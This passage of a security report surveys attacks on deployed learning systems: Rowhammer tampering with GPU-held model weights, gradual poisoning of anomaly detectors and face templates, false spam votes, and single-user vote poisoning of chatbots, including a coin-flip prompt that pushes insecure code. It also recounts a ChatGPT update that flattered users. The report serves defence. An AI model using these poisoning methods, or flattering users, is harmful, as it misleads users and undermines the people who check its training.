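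Both physical attacks caused only general damage, but later work on GPUs could allow more precise tampering. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes GeForge, which produced 1,171 bit flips on an Nvidia RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. The attacker corrupted the tables that control which parts of memory a program can reach, and could then read and write the GPU's memory and, through it, the host computer's. TechSpot reports that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech also reached the core of the host's operating system through GDDR6 memory.

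An attacker with that much access no longer has to find a weak memory cell that holds the right weight. They can write any values they like, including a ROME edit that changes a single fact. For an owner worried about subtle tampering, this may be the more serious use of Rowhammer, although the attackers in these demonstrations took control of the computer and didn't edit a model.

### Error-correcting memory

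The main hardware defence is error-correcting memory, or ECC. It stores a few extra bits with each chunk of data and uses them to check the chunk when a program reads it. The usual design corrects one flipped bit per chunk and detects two.

A toy error-correcting code stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, giving 0001, the memory can restore 0000. Two flips give 0011, which is equally close to both valid patterns, so the memory can only report an error. Three flips give 0111, which looks the same as 1111 with one flip, so the memory wrongly changes it to 1111 and gives no warning. Real codes need far fewer extra bits, but three flips can defeat them in the same way.

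Nvidia relied on this defence after GPUHammer, telling customers in July 2025 that the researchers had found that enabling ECC mitigated the problem. In August 2026 the same University of Toronto group published a stronger attack called GPUThor. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports results for four Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Across all four cards, 387 of the 16-byte chunks had two flips and only two chunks had three.

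The researchers then switched on ECC on an RTX A6000 and attacked one section of its memory for a day. The card reported 11 errors it could not correct and missed one other. Each reported error stopped every program on the card and left it unusable until someone reset it. One undetected error is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the ratio is typical, an attacker would crash the card about 11 times for each undetected change. An owner who investigated the crashes would have a good chance of discovering the attack before it altered an important weight. However, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor could still take over the host on all four cards with ECC enabled.

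Lin, Qu and Saileshwar note that on cards with GDDR memory, ECC can slow programs down and leave less memory for data. Yamamoto and Matsuura add that these cards commonly have ECC off by default and that cloud customers can often disable it themselves.

According to CyberInsider (2026), the Toronto researchers reported GPUThor to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division in April 2026, and Nvidia updated its guidance in August. The researchers advise owners not to share a GPU between customers, to restrict untrusted GPU programs and to monitor the GPU's memory error count. ECC is still worth enabling because it corrects the great majority of flips and reveals many of the others.

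### Who could carry out an attack

All of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine that holds the model, so sending prompts to a chatbot is not enough. An attacker can run a program there when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU, or when an owner runs untrusted code on a private machine. The attacker also needs memory with suitable weak cells and some influence over where in memory the model's data are stored.

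The physical attacks described here used ordinary server memory or GDDR6, whereas Nvidia's data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar knew of no Rowhammer research on newer generations of high-bandwidth memory, so their results are weak evidence about the hardware behind the largest chatbots.

In *GPUThor*, written for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls this kind of server attack complex and largely theoretical. That seems fair for an owner who runs a model on a dedicated machine with ECC enabled and no outside code. That owner probably has more to fear from a stolen password or a poisoned batch of data. The risk is higher for a business that rents time on a shared workstation card with ECC off, because the researchers designed GPUHammer for a similar setting.

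### The research behind CNN's report

In October 2026 CNN reported that hackers could tamper with AI hardware to make chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The research came from Eclypsium, which sells security products for hardware and the software built into it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a joint project with Nvidia.

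A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. It also describes a tampered model that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

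The published accounts describe a method other than Rowhammer. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation that a component with enough privileges can change a model in memory after the usual checks have finished. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the operating system and graphics drivers among the possible routes and identifies the host computer as the easiest target. The attack therefore resembles Stojaczyk and Tinoco's in that the attacker writes new weights directly.

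ECC does not protect against a direct write, because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever values a program stores. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access can block them. Those controls would not necessarily stop Rowhammer, which changes memory that the attacking program has no permission to write to. To detect both kinds of attack, an owner has to check the model's weights directly.

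### Checking weights while the model runs

A signature on the model's file does not cover the weights in memory. The owner can check these with a runtime checksum, a short value calculated from all the weights. The owner stores the checksum when the model loads, then recalculates it from time to time and compares the result with the stored value.

The simplest checksum adds up all the weights as integers. Any single flip changes the total, but an attacker who can write to memory could raise one weight by 1 and lower another by 1, leaving the total the same. A cryptographic hash would detect this change but takes more computation.

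Either kind of check has to read every weight. A model with eight billion weights of two bytes each occupies 16 gigabytes, which a card can read in 0.02 seconds at 800 gigabytes per second. Checking once a minute would use about 0.03% of the card's reading time, plus the time for the calculation. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested a similar defence for the much smaller blocks of stored results. Their software checked each block before using it for a new batch of requests, which limited the damage from a flip to a single batch, and they found the slowdown negligible.

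If the weights are checked once a minute, the model can still give bad answers for up to a minute. An attacker with full write access could also change the weights, get the answer they want and restore the old values before the next check. An attacker who controls the operating system could make the checking program report a match. The comparison is more trustworthy on separate hardware that reads the weights directly, but this adds expense and gives the owner another system to protect.

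### Renewing the reference after an update

An incremental learner needs a new reference value after every legitimate update. Calculating it from the current contents of memory can make an undetected fault part of the accepted model.

Suppose the alarm stores its parameters as 8-bit integers in hundredths, as 100, 100 and −100. Their sum, 100, is the reference. Rowhammer then flips one bit of b and changes it from −100 to −36. Before the next check, the alarm receives the readings (0.6, 0.5) with the correct label "no fault". Both the original and the damaged alarm would have sounded, so the perceptron rule makes the same correction in either case and subtracts 6, 5 and 10 from the three parameters:

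| | w₁ | w₂ | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 94 | 95 | −110 | 79 |
| Result after the flip | 94 | 95 | −46 | 143 |

The owner can detect the flip by calculating the new reference from the old one and the update. The update subtracts 21 in total, so the new sum should be 100 − 21 = 79. The sum in memory is 143, and the difference of 64 reveals the flip. If the owner instead calculates the new reference from memory, it will be 143, and every later check will pass.

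Comparing the weights with the old reference just before the update would also have caught this flip, but it would miss one that happened between that check and the update. Carrying the reference forward catches both. An attacker can still easily fool a plain sum by making changes that cancel out, so a stronger version multiplies each parameter by its own secret number before adding. An attacker who doesn't know those numbers cannot work out which changes would cancel. The method also needs exact arithmetic, so with fractional weights the owner has to account for the rounding when the computer stores each new value.

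It may be simpler to update and serve the model on separate machines. The update machine has ECC and no outside users. It holds a verified copy of the model, applies each update to that copy, calculates the new reference and sends the weights to the serving machine. Updates never start from the serving machine's weights, so a flip there can still cause bad answers until the next check, but it disappears when the new version loads. This requires a second machine and a second copy of the model.

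The new reference also needs protection, because an attacker who can replace it can change the weights and supply a matching checksum. The update process should therefore sign each reference with a key that the serving machine does not hold, so that an attacker who takes over that machine cannot approve their own changes. The signed record should also include a version number, because otherwise an attacker could restore an old model along with its old reference, and the two would still match.

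## Dragging an anomaly detector one accepted example at a time

Signatures, replays and memory checks don't help against an attacker who only sends data and lets the approved learning procedure change the model. One safeguard is to let the model learn only from inputs it already classifies as normal. Researchers have worked out how much protection this gives for one simple anomaly detector.

An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike the ones it learned from. Security teams use such detectors to catch attacks that nobody has catalogued. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that keeps learning from the traffic it accepts. They gave a fuller account in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012).

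### The detector and the attacker

The detector turns each input into a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space. It stores the average of n past inputs, called the centroid or centre c, and accepts a new input x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

that is, if x lies no further than a fixed radius r from the centre. The decision boundary is a circle in two dimensions and a sphere in three. The detector adds every accepted input to its average and ignores the rest. Kloft and Laskov kept r fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and because a radius that learned from data would give attackers something else to poison.

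The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input that currently lies outside its boundary, such as a request that breaks into a web server. They can send new inputs but can't change or delete stored ones. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker also knows the algorithm and the current centre. This assumption is cautious but realistic, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can average it to get roughly the same centre.

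### The best input to send

Every input that the detector accepts has the form c + b, where b is a step no longer than r. If the detector gives the new input a weight of 1/n, the centre moves by b/n. Let a be an arrow of length 1 that points from the original centre towards the target. Only the part of b that points along a brings the target closer to acceptance, and that part is largest when b has the full length r and points the same way as a. The best input is therefore

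x = c + r·a

which lies on the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts it and the centre moves, which moves the edge as well, so the next input can lie slightly further out.

Kloft and Laskov measured the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by the radius r. A target four radii from the original centre is three radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needs D = 3.

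Suppose a detector monitors the temperature of a machine. Its average over ten readings is 50 degrees, and it accepts any reading within 10 degrees of the average. Each new reading has a weight of one tenth when the average is updated. An attacker who wants the detector to accept 85 degrees must raise the average to 75, a shift of 2.5 times the 10-degree acceptance radius. They report 60, which the detector accepts, and the average becomes 51. They then report 61, and it becomes 52. After 25 false readings, the average reaches 75 without setting off an alarm.

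### Remembering and forgetting

The temperature detector follows what Kloft and Laskov call the average-out rule. It keeps n fixed by removing one copy of the current average whenever it adds an input:

new centre = c + (x − c)/n

Each attack input moves the centre by r/n, so after i of them D = i/n.

If the detector remembers everything instead, each new input counts for less than the one before. Starting from n honest inputs, the k-th attack input has a weight of 1/(n + k), which gives

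D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging this, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) inputs, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. In the temperature example, the attacker would need 118 false readings rather than 25. For n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows:

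| Displacement needed, in radii | Attack inputs if the detector remembers everything (at least) | Attack inputs under average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Keeping all past examples makes it much harder for an attacker to drag the detector to a distant target, but makes little difference if the target is just outside the boundary. All the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later tested were just outside it.

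Other rules for choosing which stored input to remove are no safer. Removing one at random gives the same displacement on average. Kloft and Laskov group removing the oldest input with random removal, but it can make the centre even easier to drag, because the honest inputs that keep the centre near its starting point are removed first. With a window of n = 1,000, an attacker who always sends the edge input reaches D = 3 after about 1,670 inputs.

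Removing the stored input nearest to the new one preserves variety in the window, but the centre still moved at a steady pace when Kloft and Laskov simulated 500 attack inputs against a window of 100. The centre moved faster when each input contained more measurements. With 100 measurements per input, the rule was less safe than average-out.

### What forgetting is for

A detector has to discard old data to adapt to changes in honest traffic. Suppose that traffic changes permanently, but not enough for the detector to reject it. Under average-out with n = 1,000, the centre covers about 63% of the distance to the new average over the next 1,000 inputs. If the detector instead retains 100,000 earlier inputs, its centre covers only about 1%, but an attacker would need at least 1.9 million inputs to drag it to D = 3.

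Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With a window ten times as large, the attack needs ten times as many inputs, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adapt. The update rule treats 25 false temperature readings the same as 25 true ones from a machine that is running hotter.

### When honest data pull the centre back

An attacker rarely supplies all the data. Suppose they supply a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) and honest users supply the rest, and the honest inputs still average out at the original centre. Under average-out, an attack input moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, and an honest one moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per input is

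[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), where the push and the pull balance. After i inputs of both kinds, the expected displacement is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν)

The part in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the expected displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν) but never passes it. This limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data, 0.25 radii with 20%, and 3 radii with 75%.

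The limit, in radii, equals the number of attack inputs per honest input. To reach a target 0.18 radii outside the boundary, an attacker has to send about 18 inputs for every 100 honest ones, and sending them at a lower rate for longer doesn't help. Kloft and Laskov rightly call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one. A larger window slows the attack but doesn't change the limit.

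The limit applies only to the average displacement, though, and the centre fluctuates around that average as honest inputs vary. For ν = 5% and n = 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii. An attacker who waits for a favourable fluctuation might therefore get a target slightly beyond 0.053 radii accepted. Larger windows reduce the fluctuation. When Kloft and Laskov simulated 500,000 inputs with a window of 100,000, the centre followed the formula closely. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) uses the same mixture of honest and malicious data to derive certified limits for other online learners.

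### When the detector rejects honest data

The formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest input however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov (2010), an earlier report with the same title as their 2012 paper, called this assumption "rather artificial". It makes a large difference when ν is high. All honest inputs lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved more than two radii, the detector rejects them all and they no longer pull the centre back. An attacker with 75% of the data could then keep moving the centre indefinitely, past the formula's limit of 3 radii.

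The same thing can happen with a much smaller share. Suppose the honest temperature readings are spread evenly between 40 and 60 degrees, and the detector has a large window. When the centre reaches 55, the detector rejects honest readings below 45, which would have pulled the centre back the hardest. The total pull from the accepted honest readings is strongest when the centre reaches 60, and then it weakens. An attacker with more than 20% of the readings can overcome this pull at its strongest and move the centre as far as they like, although the formula gives a limit of 2.5 degrees for a share of 20%.

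Even an attacker with 5% of the readings would move the centre by about 1.1 degrees, rather than the 0.5 the formula gives. The formula is this far off because many honest readings in this example lie near the boundary. It is more accurate when most honest readings lie well inside the boundary.

### A limit on false alarms

Each honest input that the detector rejects is a false alarm, which gives the operator a warning. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state whenever its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. If honest inputs are spread symmetrically about the original centre along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement is at most

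[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 for a detector that accepts every honest input. In the temperature example, a false-alarm limit of 5% would stop the attack once the centre had moved 1 degree.

The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours, checking the rate, and only then applying the update. Someone has to determine which alarms are false, either by reviewing them or by testing the detector on inputs known to be legitimate. A genuine change in the traffic can also cause false alarms, and the limit on the false-alarm rate would then stop the detector from learning when it needs to adapt.

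### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov spent ten days recording 145,069 requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and sampled 2,950 of them. Their targets were 69 attack samples based on 20 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gave a space with about 16.8 million dimensions.

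A real attacker can send only points in this space that correspond to strings of bytes. Kloft and Laskov approximated the best input by joining ordinary requests. An attacker could hide the result in a part of the request that web servers ignore, although its length might attract attention. These approximations made the attack roughly half as fast as the average-out theory predicts. Even so, an attacker who supplied all the data needed to replace only 2% to 35% of a 250-request window, or about 5 to 88 requests. The detector in this test removed the nearest stored input, which is the most complicated rule to attack.

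Kloft and Laskov then worked out what share of the traffic an attacker would need. A typical sample of each exploit lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives ν = D/(1 + D), which puts the required share between 5.5% and 15.2%. They simulated attacks with the nearest and the furthest exploits against an average-out detector:

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
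|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate because the displacements were small enough that the detector kept accepting nearly all honest requests. The detector started with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and Kloft and Laskov judged that a limit of 0.5% wouldn't disrupt normal operation. But they drew the honest requests at random from a fixed pool, so the honest average could not change during an attack. The tests therefore don't show how well the limits work when traffic changes for legitimate reasons, and handling such changes is the main reason to use an incremental learner.

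The operator also can't measure the distance to an attack that nobody has seen yet. Bhargava's *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* addresses this by estimating the fewest poisoned inputs an unknown attack would be expected to need.

### The same attack on other detectors

Some face recognition systems also learn from the inputs they accept, adding new images to a stored template of the owner's face to cope with changes such as facial hair and age. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attack in which someone with access to the camera gradually adds their own face to the template. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern that makes the system place their face close enough to the owner's to be accepted. After each success, they wear a new pair that disguises them a little less.

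Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this on photographs of 1,000 attacker–victim pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without the glasses. An attacker who knew the recognition network, but had only one picture of the victim and no access to the template, succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. An attacker who didn't know the network succeeded in about 15% of cases.

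These systems stored every image they accepted, but that gives little protection when the template is small. Lovisotto and colleagues set up their system with ten images per person. If a centroid detector starts with ten inputs, ten attack inputs can move its centre by up to ln 2, or 0.69, radii under the logarithmic formula. The attack also hardly changed the system's error rates, so a limit on false alarms might well have missed it.

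Lovisotto and colleagues proposed looking at the direction of the updates instead, because an attacker has to keep moving the template in the same direction. Their method detected over 99% of attacks after two injected images. It was less reliable at classifying single updates. When they set it to make false alarms and misses equally common, each occurred 7–14% of the time. A legitimate change that continues in one direction, such as a growing beard, can look like an attack.

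Results for neural networks that monitor industrial equipment are mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that one such detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks tested. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) described a gradual attack that worked even though the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alert. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have still studied poisoning these detectors much less than evading them after training.

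### Limiting an attacker's share

Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying enough traffic to poison a detector on a highly visible site would probably be too expensive. Their own server, however, received about 14,500 requests a day, so even the furthest exploit would have required only about 2,600 attack requests a day, fewer than two a minute. One ordinary computer could send that many. The attacker could also choose a quiet period, such as night, when their share of the traffic could be much higher than over a whole day, because a window of 1,000 requests covered less than two hours on average.

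The operator could limit each account to one input per window. If the window holds 1,000 inputs, an attacker with one account then controls 0.1% of it, but an attacker with 50 accounts controls 5% and one with 750 controls 75%. Using many false identities this way is a Sybil attack. Limiting each internet address instead doesn't solve the problem, because criminals can rent networks of hijacked computers.

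A limit per account works only if extra accounts are hard to get. They may be hard to get in a closed network of known sensors that sign their readings, or in a system limited to a company's own employees. An attacker could still take over existing accounts, so the operator has to estimate how many could be compromised at once.

Some systems can check an input's source before learning from it. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, asks for a PIN or password before it updates a face template. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN or password can't add to the template. Apple's Face ID asks for a passcode after five failed attempts, which makes it harder to find an image the system will accept but doesn't limit how many accepted images an attacker can submit.

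If accounts are easy to open, the operator can instead reserve 95% of the window for verified sources. An attacker without access to those sources then controls at most 5%, however many accounts they open. But the cap also applies to honest unverified users. If their behaviour changes and the verified sources' behaviour doesn't, the centre moves only a twentieth of the way to the new behaviour. The verified sources therefore have to be representative of everyone else.

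An operator who can't limit anyone's share can still refuse any update that would move the centre more than a set distance from the baseline. This detector learns only its centre, so limiting that distance directly limits which new inputs it can come to accept. In a neural network, parameter distance is a poor guide to behaviour. A limit of 0.05 radii would have kept out typical samples of all 20 exploits, whatever the attacker's share. However, it would also have stopped the detector from following a larger legitimate change until someone had examined the new data and approved a new baseline.

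## Spam filters and language models that learn from their users

Many services collect corrections from their users. An email user who clicks "not spam" labels the message, and a chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up gives a similar signal. These clicks reveal errors that the company would otherwise miss, but an attacker can give false feedback, which is much easier than crafting inputs that an anomaly detector will accept.

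### Spammers who vouched for their own mail

Google's Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The account is good evidence that spammers try this attack, but it doesn't show how well the attack works, because Bursztein did not disclose how many reports or accounts the spammers used or whether any attempt got more spam into people's inboxes.

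The tactic was already several years old. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described bots that controlled large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer.

False labels can move the boundary. Suppose a filter blocks a phrase if users have labelled more than 90% of past messages containing it as spam. The phrase has 950 spam labels and 50 legitimate ones, so the filter blocks it. A spammer then sends 56 more messages containing the phrase to accounts they control and reports them all as legitimate. The spam share falls to 950/1,056, just under 90%, so the filter lets the phrase through for everyone.

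At this threshold, one false "not spam" report cancels nine honest spam reports. The provider sets the threshold high to avoid losing genuine mail, but this also makes false "not spam" reports more powerful. A real filter weighs many features at once, and Gmail combined several classifiers with a separate reputation system, so the other parts could still block a spammer who shifted one of them.

Attackers can also make a filter block too much. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

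### Shared weights, conversations and memory

A chatbot can seem to have learned something even though its parameters haven't changed. A language model computes each reply from its parameters and the text it receives, which includes the conversation so far and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Some products also add a memory, made up of notes from the same user's earlier conversations. A user who persuades a chatbot to accept a falsehood has usually changed only this text. The falsehood may return in that user's later conversations, but other people's answers stay the same unless the company trains on the exchange or copies it into text that all users share.

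The company can check by asking the same question from a new account with an empty memory. If the new account gets the changed answer too, the cause is something that users share. The company can then run the previous weights with the same system prompt to find out whether the new weights are responsible.

Microsoft's Tay is often cited as a chatbot that users poisoned, but it is weak evidence about poisoned parameters because nobody outside the company can say whether users' messages changed the model's weights. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day or so, after users had got it to post offensive messages. PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had also learned the phrases. Repeating a phrase requires no learning,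 and a program can store phrases as text without changing a model's weights.

A much better documented change to shared weights involved no known attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

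On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without altering the weights. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Users presumably clicked honestly, but their clicks recorded whether they liked an answer, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

### Can one user change everyone's answers?

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single malicious user could change a shared model through prompts and votes alone. The attacker cannot write the model's replies, so they must first get the model to produce the false statement. They do this by prompting it to flip a coin and give one of two replies, for example that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. They then upvote the first reply and downvote the second.

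A simplified calculation explains the coin. Suppose the model gives the false reply with probability p, and each upvote raises its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker can upvote the reply only when it appears, so the expected push per prompt is proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much. In tests of the coin prompt, GPT-5 gave the attacker's reply 43% of the time. Two smaller models gave it more often, Qwen 2.5-7B at 47% and Zephyr-7B at 68%.

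Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, with a method called KTO. KTO makes upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely, and penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. The main runs used 2,000 examples, 1,800 from an ordinary preference dataset and 200 from the attacker. The attack therefore took about 200 prompts with one vote each.

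The researchers then asked about the same subjects without the coin instructions:

| What the attacker promoted | Attacker's option chosen in multiple choice | Attacker's content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal, coin prompt only | 5% → 51% | no lasting change |
| Fictional animal, coin prompt plus the question | 5% → 65% | no lasting change |
| False financial news | 34% → 80.7% | no lasting change |
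| Code that skips a security check | 53% after training | 60% after training |

Most people ask a chatbot open questions, and on these the attack was less successful than its striking multiple-choice results. For the fictional animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The code result is more worrying because it carried over to normal use. The insecure option tells a program not to verify that it has reached the genuine website, which could let an attacker intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to make the insecure way more likely.

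Adding honest votes protected the model less than one might expect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this is because the malicious votes all push in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to oppose them. They did not test how far this holds for a service that collects millions of votes.

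The training method mattered more than the researchers' summary suggests. They repeated the fictional-animal attack with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and called the effects comparable, but the rates they reported were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers.

### How companies use feedback

The researchers in this experiment built the feedback log themselves, without votes from real users, and trained directly on it without filtering. Companies may put several steps between a vote and a change in the model.

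Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people left on replies from Meta's chatbot to train a separate reward model, which predicts which replies will get a heart. They then used its scores to train a 70-billion-parameter language model, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They also penalised the language model for moving away from its starting version. An attacker would first have to distort the reward model's scores, which would then have to outweigh those for helpfulness and safety.

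Hearts are rare, however, which makes each one more influential. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so Han and colleagues oversampled them until they made up 10% of a million training examples. An attacker who got 1,000 false hearts into that set would supply 1% of the positive examples. The researchers kept adversarial feedback in the data and relied on the safety reward to counter it. In a live test, the higher weight on hearts brought 28% more of them. The researchers also found that too much weight could lead a model to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

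Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its models much faster. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, with a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. They call this unusual and say that most providers use fixed datasets or paid labellers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent that could produce a new version every five hours. Neither post discusses malicious users. The agent's loop uses billions of tokens per update, which would dilute one person's feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the agent's next major version with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

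Two papers from 2026 support the general risk, though neither repeats the single-user attack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO training. The resulting backdoor worked 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned pairs. Here too, the learned preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote. *DPOison-VL* had more success with a model that handles images and text. It poisoned 8% of the data, and the effect lasted through five passes over the data. In both papers, the attacker could supply whole training pairs, while a chatbot user can only vote on what the model produces.

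### Limits on each account

Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. For example, a user's first vote could count fully, the second as half a vote, the third as a third of a vote, and so on. The 200 votes in the Hillel experiment would then count as 5.9 votes if they came from one account, 58.6 if they were spread evenly over 20 accounts, and 200 if each came from a different account.

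As with the anomaly detector, this works only if extra accounts are hard to get. Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, and attributes much of its growth to the limits websites impose. Hijacked accounts are harder to screen out than new ones because they have a real history and owner.

People who don't intend an attack may also exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of training on pooled anonymous feedback, a rater generally benefits from doing so. Capping the number of votes doesn't remove this incentive.

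### Weighting votes by reputation

A company can instead trust accounts according to their record. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) tested this on a related problem, where auditors vote on whether add-ons for language models are safe. With 40% of auditors malicious, the vote approved 0.84% of the malicious add-ons when new auditors started with 10% of the maximum reputation, and 7.89% when they started with 40% of the maximum. A low starting reputation therefore helps against a sudden wave of fake accounts.

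An attacker can build a better reputation before attacking. *MiniRep* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents that debate an answer, describes a malicious agent that answers honestly until it has a high reputation and then submits a wrong answer. Its proposed defence examines the quality of each new answer as well as the agent's reputation.

An attacker who wants to keep a good reputation must be more restrained. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a system that compares each rater with a noisy measurement of the truth. If a truthful rater differs from that measurement by σ on average, an attacker whose average difference is no larger can bias their feedback by at most 2σ. The paper concludes that such an attacker is effectively harmless, but that seems too optimistic when several work together. If 20 of 100 equally trusted raters each add a bias of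 2σ in the same direction, they move the average by 0.4σ, and they can do this in every update.

Reputation systems can also penalize honest disagreement. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes learning how far to trust each rater and reversing the feedback of raters who are consistently wrong. It warns that this could override a legitimate minority view when people have different values.

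### Waiting before training

A delay between collecting votes and training on them gives the company time to find hijacked accounts and discard their votes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for surges of praise for behaviour that would normally trigger a safety refusal. The Gmail campaigns were large enough for Google to notice, but an attacker who needs only 200 votes could cast two a day for 100 days.

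The evidence for delay comes mainly from experience rather than controlled tests. OpenAI recognised the flattery problem after monitoring the released model for two days, so a slower release would have exposed fewer people to it. But waiting does not make false votes easier to recognise. Delay is most useful if the signed record of each update also identifies the account behind each vote, so that the company can remove an attacker's votes before retraining.

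### Human review and the choice of raters

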